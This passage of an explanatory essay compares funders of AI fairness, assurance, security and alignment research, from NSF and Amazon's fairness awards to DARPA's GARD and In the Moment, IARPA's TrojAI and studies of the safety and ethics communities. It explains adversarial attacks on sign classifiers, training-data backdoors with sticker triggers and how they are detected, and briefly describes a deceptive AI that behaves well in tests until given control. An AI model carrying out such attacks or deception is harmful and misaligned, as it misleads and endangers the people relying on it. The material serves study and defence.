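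The conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity disappears if the base rates are equal or the software never makes a mistake. But even perfect software would mark 50% of one group and 20% of the other, which violates demographic parity. A harmless defendant has most reason to care about false positives, while a judge deciding how much weight to give a mark needs to know its precision. Demographic parity has more appeal when the records are unreliable. If the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same behaviour, the 50% base rate partly reflects that bias, and software with equal error rates will still reproduce it.

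### The awards

NSF announced 10 awards in March 2020, 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022, for a total of 34. The first 10 went to 35 researchers, according to Amazon Science's *National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, awards 11 Fairness in AI*. NSF's *NSF and Amazon collaborate to advance fairness in AI* (2021) lists the 11 second-round projects without amounts. For the third round, NSF's *NSF and Amazon continue collaboration that strengthens and supports fairness* (2022) gives a total of up to $9.5 million, or about $730,000 per project.

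Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness in* lists amounts for the same 13 projects that add up to only about $6.26 million. Ten of them are below NSF's $600,000 minimum, so the list probably leaves out one partner's share. NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that its own award listings include only the money it paid itself, so adding them up underestimates the programme's funding. If Amazon copied its amounts from those listings, the company's share of the final round was at most about $3.2 million, or a third of the total rather than half.

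### What the projects studied

One project asked members of the public which kind of fairness they wanted from bail software. Brookings reports that respondents slightly preferred an algorithm with the same false positive rate for two racial groups to one that was equally accurate for both. Accuracy means the share of all predictions that are right, which in the example above is 80% for group A and 92% for group B. Brookings also reports that COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used, was fair in its total accuracy but produced more false positives for Black defendants. The respondents' slight preference is useful evidence about which mistake people mind more, but a court could have good reasons to protect defendants in ways that most respondents would not choose.

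NSF and Amazon announced the other projects by their aims, so the announcements show what the programme paid for rather than what it achieved.

A Harvard team led by Yiling Chen questioned whether the usual criteria help the people they are meant to protect. In the bail example, an engineer could equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's from 5% to 20%. The software would then wrongly mark 160 harmless members of group B instead of 40, and nobody in group A would be better off. The team proposed to use methods from economics to judge systems partly by people's welfare, and to apply the results to software used in deciding where to resettle refugees.

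Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns at the University of Pennsylvania addressed the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers usually look for the model h that solves

minimise error(h), subject to |FPR_A(h) − FPR_B(h)| ≤ ε,

where FPR is the false positive rate and ε is the largest gap allowed. A smaller ε leaves fewer models to choose from, so the best remaining model cannot be more accurate on the same data and will often be less so. Adding another group to protect has the same effect. Roth and Kearns argued that this way of stating the problem sets groups against one another and makes agreement harder, and they wanted to find another.

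At the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson's team worked on speech recognition, which often works badly for people with disabilities or regional or foreign accents. A program's average error can be low even when some users get poor results. If it misunderstands 5% of words for nine users in ten and 25% for the tenth, its average error is 7%. The team proposed to count a recogniser as working well only if it works well for every group. It planned to test programs as black boxes, run further tests to identify the speech sounds causing the trouble, and then develop training methods that guarantee equal performance across the groups in the available data. This resembles the Stanford project that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015, which trained models for the worst of several plausible conditions. A University of Texas at Dallas team studied distribution shift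 directly, using the example of loan software that learned from applicants' jobs and incomes before the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed them.

A 2021 project on "crowd audits" dealt with bias that no single person can detect alone. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job cannot tell whether the reason is her sex, her browsing history or chance. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women install a tool that records the advertisements they see, and 180 of the men but only 110 of the women see the one for that job, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The men and women may also differ in ways other than sex, so the result would justify an investigation but would not prove discrimination.

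Two projects studied what happens after software produces a result. Researchers at Bowling Green State University planned to generate explanations for the scores that juvenile courts use to estimate whether a young person will offend again, and to test whether the explanations helped both young people and officials understand the scores. DARPA's researchers had explained systems to their operators, but had no particular reason to explain them to the people the systems judged. A New York University team set out to build tools for identifying bias in prosecutors' decisions. Brookings suggests that this work may have grown out of an evaluation in Virginia, where giving judges risk scores did not improve public safety and unintentionally put more young defendants in prison. Even a score that satisfied every criterion in the bail example could have that effect if judges responded to it unevenly.

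### The dispute over Amazon's money

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected to the arrangement in the journal *Nature* in 2019. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), he saw it as part of a wider effort by technology companies to shape the debate on AI ethics, which also included Facebook's funding of an ethics centre in Munich and a Google ethics board that soon closed. He argued that organisations working on fair AI must have public funding, peer review and openness to civil society. He also wanted governments to make companies share properly protected data with publicly funded researchers.

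Amazon replied that it had no part in choosing the winners. When it announced the programme, it stated that NSF would decide independently under its own review process. NSF's rules barred Amazon from taking part in the review, observing it or seeing the proposals. NSF would tell the company only how many proposals had arrived, from how many organisations, and how the ratings were distributed. After the winners were chosen, NSF would pass on their names and budgets so that Amazon could pay its share. In the 2021 call, NSF also barred Amazon's employees and consultants from taking part in that capacity, though a professor who did some work for the company could still apply through a university.

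These rules are a good answer to the suspicion that Amazon would pick friendly researchers, but they don't address the choice of research questions. In the calls, the partners said their goal was trustworthy systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", and Brookings pointed out that large technology companies would gain enormously from greater public trust in AI. Every proposal also had to show computational innovation and include plans for testing or use in real systems. A researcher who suspected that courts should not use risk scores at all would have found it hard to write a competitive proposal on those terms.

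The awards funded research relevant to Amazon's business, including online advertising, personalised pricing, public audits of online systems, and speech recognition, which the company sells through its Alexa assistant. Brookings found no reason to believe the partnership had compromised NSF's independence, and none of the grantees it contacted had concerns about the selection. But those grantees had benefited from the selection, and Brookings discloses that NSF and Amazon are both among its donors.

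The contract terms gave Amazon more of a role after selection. It paid its share under a separate contract or as a gift, managed at its own discretion, so a researcher whose results embarrassed the company would have relied on it for part of the project's budget. It could also require progress reports, telephone calls and visits to the laboratory. There is no evidence that Amazon used this position to influence anyone. NSF kept its own project reports from the company and told researchers not to give Amazon anything confidential. Amazon's scientists could advise a project only with the researchers' consent and could not direct the work.

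Researchers had to release their code under a permissive open-source licence, such as BSD or Apache, which lets anybody use it, including in commercial products whose own code stays secret. NSF and Amazon generally ruled out licences like the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code too. Permissive licences suit companies, but they also let Amazon's competitors use the code on the same terms. Researchers could apply for patents, but had to give both NSF and Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence that each could pass on to others. Amazon could therefore use inventions that taxpayers had helped to fund without paying royalties, while a competitor might have to pay.

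The rules also did not require Amazon to let researchers examine its own records, the data that Benkler wanted. Amazon could offer software, computing power and advice, though by 2021 NSF limited the software to products already available to the public. A team studying discrimination in online pricing would have had to find data elsewhere or collect it from outside the company, as the crowd auditors planned to do.

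NSF defended the partnership in an email to AIwire, arguing that it gave university researchers real problems to work on, linked students with employers and produced open results that anyone could use. Brookings added that companies may take more notice of research they fund. As an example of what could follow, it mentioned a fairness measure proposed by Sandra Wachter of Oxford and her colleagues, which Amazon built into one of its cloud services, making it easily available to many data scientists. This doesn't show that funding led Amazon to adopt the measure, since Brookings does not present Wachter's work as part of FAI.

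Benkler proposed a larger public budget for independent research instead. Without Amazon, NSF's $10 million would have supported roughly half as many projects of the same size, unless another funder, such as one of the foundations funding AI ethics work at the time, had contributed.

### After the last round

The programme ended after its third round. Todd Leen, one of its directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away from these important research issues" and that its general computer science directorate would take over FAI's mission. Fairness researchers could still apply to NSF but would compete with the rest of computer science, as safety researchers had under NSF's 2015 letter. Brookings warned that the change would leave the research without a clear budget line or a combined report on its results, and suggested reserving $5 million to $10 million a year for fairness research.

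In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and those on misinformation. This clearly put some FAI projects at risk. The University of Connecticut's project covered both subjects, using AI to find false or biased health information that disproportionately harms minority groups. One of the University of Maryland's projects aimed to improve graduation rates among under-represented students.

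By then, however, most of the money had probably been spent. Awards lasted up to three years, so the grants of 2020 should have ended by 2023, and those of 2022 were near their end unless NSF had extended them. The programme's page, *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, lists the opportunity only as archived and does not show whether the terminations affected any FAI project. Amazon had paid under separate agreements, so the end of an NSF grant would not automatically have cancelled the company's share.

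## Funders that did not fit the division, 2017 to 2022

Several smaller programmes did not fit the division suggested by the largest ones, in which philanthropists paid for alignment and government agencies paid for assurance, explainability and fairness. A group of wealthy donors paid for research on fairness, a British charity paid for safety engineering, and in 2022 DARPA announced a programme on alignment.

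Funders may have used different vocabularies because they were different kinds of organisation or because they worried about different harms. If the kind of funder mattered, private donors should have sounded like Open Philanthropy whatever they worried about, whereas if the harm mattered, a charity and an agency that feared the same harm should have sounded alike. These cases help to test the two explanations where their predictions differ, but they cannot show how often the simple division holds, because they were chosen as apparent exceptions.

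### Private money for fairness

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began on 10 January 2017 with $27 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the fund as it was closing, reported that it raised $26 million. The difference is probably Pallotta's pledge, which they do not list. They counted $23.3 million in awards to 39 grantees, more than the roughly $20 million that NSF and Amazon planned to spend on Fairness in AI.

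Like Open Philanthropy's main donors, Hoffman and Omidyar had made their fortunes from internet companies, but they had different concerns. Their announcement mentioned loans, news and criminal justice, and one of its headings was "Advancing accountable and fair AI". The fund, which later called itself the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, wanted technology to support "fairness, human autonomy, and justice", and described its areas of work as "near-term". Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, had explained in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was not mainly concerned with the AI systems of the time.

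The fund did resemble Open Philanthropy in how it chose researchers. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* said that no open call was planned. Etulain and colleagues describe a "Silicon Valley mindset" of quick decisions without an overly formal process. About 62% of the money went to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, which jointly ran the fund's work. Another 29 grants, worth $8.1 million, came through the contacts of those two institutions and the fund's director, Tim Hwang. The fund eventually held one open call, on AI and the news. Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* reports more than 500 applications for seven awards totalling $750,000. The kind of funder therefore seems to have affected how researchers were chosen more than the vocabulary used.

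Some of the money went to the same technical questions that NSF would take up two years later. Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative announced $400,000 for teams led by Moritz Hardt at Berkeley, whose example about false names the White House had borrowed in 2016, and Zachary Lipton at Carnegie Mellon. One product was WhyNot, a software package for simulating decisions that change the world they are based on. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan to somebody who repays with probability p changes the score on average by

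75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A bank that tried to be fair by approving equal shares of two groups might lend to people with a 50% chance of repaying. Their scores would fall by an average of 37.5 points, and the group would find it harder to borrow next time. A test of fairness on one day's decisions would miss this.

The fund gave Finale Doshi-Velez's laboratory at Harvard $135,000 to study how judges' decisions change when they can see the main factors behind a defendant's risk score. This was close to DARPA's research on explanations for drone operators making decisions about a machine, except that judges decide about another person's freedom. The fund also gave $166,714 to FAT ML, a small annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency held alongside the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers used the money to turn the workshop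 into a separate conference, which grew quickly and became part of the Association for Computing Machinery.

Private donors could also pay for opposition to a technology, which NSF's rules made difficult. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts received $500,000 and campaigned against government use of face surveillance. It also worked with the fund to urge caution about a state proposal to require risk scores before trial. Etulain and colleagues found that one in four grantees linked their work to specific changes in policy or practice, including a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Most of these links were the grantees' own claims, and the evaluators did not try to establish what would have happened without the money.

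The fund's interests occasionally overlapped with those of the philanthropists who feared advanced AI. It gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group led by Allan Dafoe, for work that included AI experts' forecasts. Before the fund started, the Media Lab had built Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a driverless car should save in a crash. The fund wanted to know how designers could build such moral intuitions into machines. The Future of Life Institute had paid Stuart Russell to study a similar question, but the fund did not present the question as a problem of controlling powerful AI.

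### Charity and government money for safe machines

The Lloyd's Register Foundation is a British charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a company that has inspected ships for safety since the eighteenth century. In 2016 the foundation published a review of robotics and autonomous systems. According to the University of York, the review found that assuring and regulating these systems, particularly their safety, was one of the biggest obstacles to gaining their benefits. In response, the foundation and the university announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2017, led by John McDermid, a professor of software safety at York.

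The Assuring Autonomy International Programme had a five-year contract from January 2018, with £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation and about £2 million from the University of York for management and leadership (*Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, 2018). The foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* confirms the £10 million. The programme paid for research at York, training, free guidance for developers and regulators, and "demonstrator" projects that worked on assurance in particular industries. The university's *AAIP press release* (2018) invited proposals for up to ten demonstrators, at up to £500,000 each, on "assuring the safety of robotics and autonomous systems". A year later, five teams working on subjects such as driving, social care and manufacturing shared just over £1.2 million (University of York, *£1.2 million invested in research to build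 trust and confidence*, 2019). The programme had funded 26 demonstrators when it closed in 2023.

There is strong evidence that a funder's type did not decide its vocabulary. DARPA had announced Assured Autonomy, for military vehicles, in the same year, 2017. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a ship-safety charity, and DARPA, a military agency, both wanted evidence that would persuade somebody responsible to let a machine operate. McDermid's team asked what the right criteria for accepting such a machine would be, a question DARPA's teams also had to answer when they built assurance cases. Open Philanthropy, a private funder like the Foundation, instead called for work on systems that might deceive their evaluators and seek power.

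The British government then funded similar work on a larger scale. UKRI, the national research funder, committed £33 million to the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran. Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’* gave the sum as £34 million when UKRI first announced it. An EPSRC representative had spoken at the launch of the York programme in July 2018. The University of Southampton ran the central hub with Nottingham and King's College London, and announced it in *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020).

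The hub coordinated six research groups, or "nodes". ARPAS-UK, a drone industry association, lists five of them, including one on verifiability under Mohammad Reza Mousavi at Leicester, one on resilience under Radu Calinescu at York, and one on trust under Helen Hastie at Heriot-Watt. Their subjects would have suited DARPA, but UKRI justified them differently. It argued that people have to trust autonomous systems before society can benefit from them, and that a system's behaviour must be both reliable and appropriate in its "legal, ethical, and social context". The University of Southampton wanted systems to be both "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". A system can be one without the other, since people may refuse to use a safe care robot or rely on an unsafe one because it has a friendly voice.

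EPSRC (2021) added a call on responsibility, with up to £3 million for up to four 30-month grants. It particularly wanted the social sciences, arts and humanities involved, in the same year that NSF began to require a computing expert to lead each fairness project. One winner was the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose award of over £559,000 began in January 2022, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines* (2021). She studied "responsibility gaps", where it is unclear who should answer for a machine's error. If a care robot learns to skip a patient's medicine, for example, its designers may not have foreseen the error and the nurse may have had no chance to stop it.

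The British programme only partly contradicts the division, because it was a government programme that paid largely for assurance. But a public engineering funder also paid a philosopher to study responsibility, which was much closer to the interests of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund than to DARPA's work on aircraft.

### Government money against attackers

Two American programmes dealt with deliberate attacks, which neither assurance nor fairness covers well. In February 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) and called the problem an "acute safety challenge" (DARPA, 2019). In its example, a person had altered a stop sign in a way that a human driver could still read, but a self-driving car's software misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

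Very small changes can have this effect because they add up. Suppose a program decides between two signs by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the harmful direction. The total shifts by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

which may be enough to reverse the decision. If the changes were random they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.02, a hundred times smaller. Ordinary testing with noisy pictures therefore says little about how a system will do against an opponent. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many are vulnerable for much the same reason.

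DARPA objected that researchers had designed existing defences for specific attacks chosen in advance, so an attacker could switch to another. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* names Hava Siegelmann as programme manager and invites proposals for contracts, grants and other agreements. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech, under a four-year contract that Intel called "multimillion-dollar". DARPA (2021) released a public testbed, datasets and tools so that other researchers could measure their defences in the same way.

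IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, worked on sabotage during training. In 2019, it and the Army Research Office issued a call for its TrojAI programme on "Trojans", the hidden backdoors that Carnegie Mellon's Explainable AI team also studied with IARPA. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* gives the example of an enemy who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled as a speed limit sign. Anybody with a yellow sticker can then make the trained network misread a stop sign.

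GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) reports that IARPA considered it impossible to clean and secure all training data. It wanted software that would inspect a finished network and predict whether it contained a Trojan. One way to do this is to search for the trigger. For each wrong label t, the inspector looks for a patch that makes the network f give that label to pictures x of stop signs, by solving

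minimise over m and p: Σₓ loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ·|m|.

Here m marks the pixels the patch covers, p is what the patch looks like, and the last term penalises large patches. If most wrong labels need a patch over 15% of the picture but "speed limit" needs only 1%, the inspector should suspect a Trojan. This is evidence rather than proof, because a small change can also correctly change the label, as when repainting one digit turns a 30 mph sign into an 80 mph sign.

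A Trojan stays hidden during tests, like the "deceptive misgeneralisation" in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. But IARPA expected a human enemy to choose when the hidden behaviour appeared, while Open Philanthropy feared that the AI system itself would choose. A search for suspicious patches might catch a yellow square, but would not catch a system waiting for more authority. Open Philanthropy also used "deception" to mean AI systems misleading people, whereas in GARD it meant people fooling AI systems.

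### Comparing the money and the harm

Grouping the programmes by the harm they addressed, and then by who paid, gives a fairly clear result.

| Harm | Private funders | Public funders | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions about people | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | NSF, with Amazon | Fairness, accountability, transparency |
| Accidents with robots and vehicles | Lloyd's Register Foundation | DARPA's Assured Autonomy; the UK programme | Safety, assurance |
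| Attacks on AI systems | Future of Life Institute (one project in 2015) | GARD; TrojAI | Security |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Open Philanthropy; Future of Life Institute | A paragraph in the 2016 federal research plan | Alignment |

Charities and agencies in the same row mostly used similar words, while private funders in different rows did not. The last row has the least public money but is the strongest evidence of this pattern. In their paragraph on such risks, federal officials used the term "value-alignment", as a philanthropist might have.

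The main evidence for what a funder feared is what it wrote, so this reasoning risks being circular. Some evidence is independent of the calls for proposals. Lloyd's Register had inspected ships for more than two centuries before it dealt with robots, and IARPA works for intelligence agencies, whose enemies would like to sabotage their software. The words may also have come from the researchers. A funder worried about accidents is likely to consult safety engineers, who already use the word "assurance", so the harm may have shaped the vocabulary indirectly.

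### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme does not fit this pattern. DARPA (2022) announced on 3 March that it would try to "quantify the alignment of algorithms with trusted human decision-makers". The programme covered decisions in combat, medical triage and disaster relief, where there is often no single right answer and experienced commanders may reasonably disagree. Error rates, the usual measure of an AI system's quality, are of little use when it is unclear which decisions were errors.

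Turek explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that researchers would identify the attributes that guide trusted people's decisions and give each algorithm an alignment score based on them. In a simplified example, researchers might rate a trusted medic, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.8 for willingness to take risks to reach a patient and 0.3 for preferring the patients most likely to survive. An algorithm that scores 0.7 on both differs from the medic by 0.1 and 0.4, an average of 0.25, so its alignment score might be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The score depends on which medic the researchers choose and which attributes they measure. Turek defines trust as willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm, so the experiments could test whether people delegate more readily to algorithms with higher alignment scores.

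DARPA's work has something in common with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 projects on learning human preferences. But a system that imitated a trusted medic in every test while pursuing some other goal, the kind of system Open Philanthropy feared, would get a perfect score on DARPA's tests. The Institute had also paid Heather Roff to study how to keep people in control of AI-driven weapons, whereas DARPA was investigating when people would be willing to give up control of a life-or-death decision.

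DARPA may not have taken the word "alignment" from philanthropists, since it is ordinary English. The known participants also did not come mainly from philanthropic safety research. Turek had presented the results of the Explainable AI programme, and one contractor was the BBN division of RTX (formerly Raytheon), which had led a team in that programme, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values* reports. By 2022 the word had also spread to fairness research, where Etulain and colleagues described Hardt's project as an effort to "better align" algorithms with what society wants.

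Another contractor on the programme, the software company Kitware, has since reported in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its system matched human decision-makers on several attributes and earned higher trust ratings than the systems it was compared with. Kitware and its university partners produced 60 publications, some on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to make AI reflect people's differing values. The second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity and to decisions made without human supervision.

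## How far the research communities had separated, and why

Funders that feared the same harm tended to use the same words, whether they were charities or government agencies. But researchers' vocabulary doesn't establish whether they work together. Several recent studies compare who collaborates with whom, and on what, in AI safety and in AI ethics, the usual name for research on fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI on society. None of them compares philanthropically funded researchers with government-funded ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the funders.

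### Who wrote papers together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship, starting with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy systems. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, which left 11,831. A language model then discarded papers whose main subject was neither, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with at least 109.

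Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the terms it contained:

score = safety terms / (safety terms + ethics terms).

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics terms that were safety terms. A paper that mentions "reward hacking", "corrigibility" and "gender bias" scores 2/3 and counts as mixed, while a score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. They classed 2,874 papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and only 609, or 9.5%, as mixed. They scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and linked co-authors. Dropping anyone with only one paper left 4,564 authors.

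Their main result is that 83.1% of the links joined two people on the same side. For safety researchers alone the share was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These figures are consistent if, of every 1,000 links, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. The overall share is then (469 + 362)/1,000, and the share for safety is 469/(469 + 169). If the same people had chosen collaborators without regard to side, about half of the links would have been within one side, so the preference for their own side was strong.

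This calculation allows for only two groups, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) counted as mixed. It seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to a side. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of the researchers who never used the other side's terms. The mixed label is broad, since one ethics term among twenty safety terms is enough. Even so, most authors with more than one paper had used terms from both sides, which suggests that the two camps were not closed.

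The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides, a claim that Roytburg and Miller (2026) kept in the published version. The nearest figure in the detailed results is for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide, because a few prolific people ordinarily connect almost everybody else in co-authorship networks.

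The lengths of the chains are better evidence. Chains of at most five links joined 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. But such chains joined only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers were thus typically slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics, which suggests that ethics was itself several loosely connected groups.

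Roytburg and Miller did not record who paid for the work, and their labels do not sort papers by funder. "Explainability", "out-of-distribution" and "formal verification" are all safety terms, so a paper from either of DARPA's programmes would usually count as safety, as would one from MIRI. "Meaningful human control" is an ethics term, so Heather Roff's work on weapons would probably count as ethics, although the Future of Life Institute paid for it as AI safety. None of the 12 conferences specialises in formal methods or aircraft engineering, where much of the research on verifying vehicles appears. The data start in 2020, five years after the Institute's first grants. They are evidence that researchers were working apart, but not of when or why they separated.

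### What each side studied

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped topics instead of people. Their 1,770 ethics papers come from the two main ethics conferences, both of which began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from work by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI and OpenAI. Whereas Roytburg and Miller relied on a paper's wording, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed it as ethics or safety by its source. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed.

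Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers wrote about people who cannot appeal automated decisions and companies that collect data without consent. Safety researchers wrote about agents that take dangerous actions while learning and systems that might improve themselves. Both sides worried about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that nobody can explain.

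Ethics and safety researchers often studied the same subject for different purposes. Ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations of a system so that somebody could be held to account after it failed, while safety researchers wanted explanations that would help prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also frequently involved the people a system would affect in its design, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from safety research.

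To test whether the two literatures were growing more alike, they used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared any two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity,

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers has risen over the years, as safety papers have moved towards the ethics literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for part of the recent rise, because they make all scientific prose more alike.

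Rising similarity is compatible with the co-authorship results, because two groups can study the same problems in increasingly similar terms and still rarely write papers together.

### Inside the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how the safety community formed in 2022 and published their account in *First Monday* in 2024. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit community with its own jargon that relied heavily on trust and reputation. A talk announcement, the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), also mentions career advice as a way the community grew. It describes Ahmed's interviews with alignment researchers as a separate study, whose findings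 were still preliminary in 2025.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said that the people this community attracted had mostly studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly. Philanthropies and technology billionaires funded them.

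Ahmed's team also looked at people on the edge of the community. In another podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that some computer science professors had used FTX Future Fund money to buy time away from teaching. They thought of it as a grant like any other and did not look into the ideas behind it. Others told her that they disagreed with some of those ideas but liked the community.

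These observations give the best available account of how shared beliefs, careers and money reinforced one another. But the team started from the grants of the Future Fund, which a former Open Philanthropy officer ran, so the researchers they met first were probably closer to the network than most. Had they started from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 winners, they would have met Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who had long careers in mainstream AI. Nobody has done an equivalent analysis of DARPA's contractors, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI ethics lacks one too. It is therefore hard to tell whether the safety community was unusually inward-looking or typical of young fields.

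### Researchers with private and public money

Award lists show more directly that some researchers had both private and public funding. Dietterich, Veloso and Stuart Russell all received money from both DARPA and the Future of Life Institute. They led three of the 23 technical projects that the Institute funded in 2015, or 13%. That is a minimum, since award lists often name only the leading researcher, and DARPA ran many other programmes.

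Veloso's two projects were closely related, since both turned a system's behaviour into descriptions that people could follow. Dietterich's two had less in common, because the Institute paid him to work on recognising unfamiliar cases and DARPA paid his team to explain decisions made by machine-learning systems.

Grants to one professor from both kinds of funder are weak evidence on their own that the two communities mixed, because a professor can run two projects with different students who never meet. Dietterich's case is stronger because in June 2016 he helped to organise a workshop with MIRI researchers and also spoke alongside DARPA and NSF officials in Pittsburgh. But he and Veloso were both well known, and well-known researchers can win funding almost anywhere. A new doctoral student had far less freedom to work for both kinds of funder.

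Some researchers had funding for both safety and ethics, rather than from both philanthropy and government as Dietterich did. Allan Dafoe, for example, had a grant from the Institute, and his Oxford group had another from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, also a private funder.

### Distribution shift in the funders' words

Nearly every funder paid for research on distribution shift, but they described it in very different ways.

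| Document | What changes | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities released with the Future of Life Institute's call, 2015 | A robot meets surroundings that its designer knows only in part | Proof that it acts correctly given what it knows |
| NSF's letter on self-monitoring systems, 2015 | A system reaches the limits of its ability | The system predicts its own breakdown |
| DARPA's Explainable AI call, 2016 | New data diverge from the training data, or a mission differs from the plan | Reasons that help a user decide when to trust the system |
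| DARPA's Assured Autonomy, 2017 | The system or its environment changes after approval | Evidence of safety that engineers update during use |
| NSF and Amazon's first fairness call, 2019 | The software meets different groups of people | Algorithms that adjust quickly to each group |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2021 | New conditions bring out a goal that training never revealed | Ways to find the goal beforehand |

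The differences can be illustrated with an example from one of the fairness projects, in which loan software was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic changes applicants' jobs and incomes. An Assured Autonomy team would want a monitor that detects the unfamiliar applications and passes them to a person. An Explainable AI team would want the loan officer to see that the software relies on last year's income, which is no longer a reliable guide. A fairness team would check whether the new mistakes fall mainly on one group. Researchers applying to Open Philanthropy would consider a much more capable successor that had learned to expand lending regardless of the consequences and skilfully kept doing so until the bank failed.

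These aims can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Call the conditions during training P and the conditions in use Q, and let R be the error rate of the software, h. An engineer concerned with performance wants to limit the increase

R_Q(h) − R_P(h),

while somebody concerned with fairness wants to limit the gap between groups A and B,

|R_Q(h | A) − R_Q(h | B)|.

Suppose that 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and that the software makes mistakes on 10% of each group before the pandemic. Afterwards it makes mistakes on 8% of group A and 20% of group B. Total mistakes fall from 100 to 92, so a monitor that tracked only overall performance would show an improvement, but the gap between the groups' error rates has grown from zero to 12 percentage points. Open Philanthropy's deceptive system could do well on both measures and still be dangerous, because it would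 behave properly until somebody gave it control of the money.

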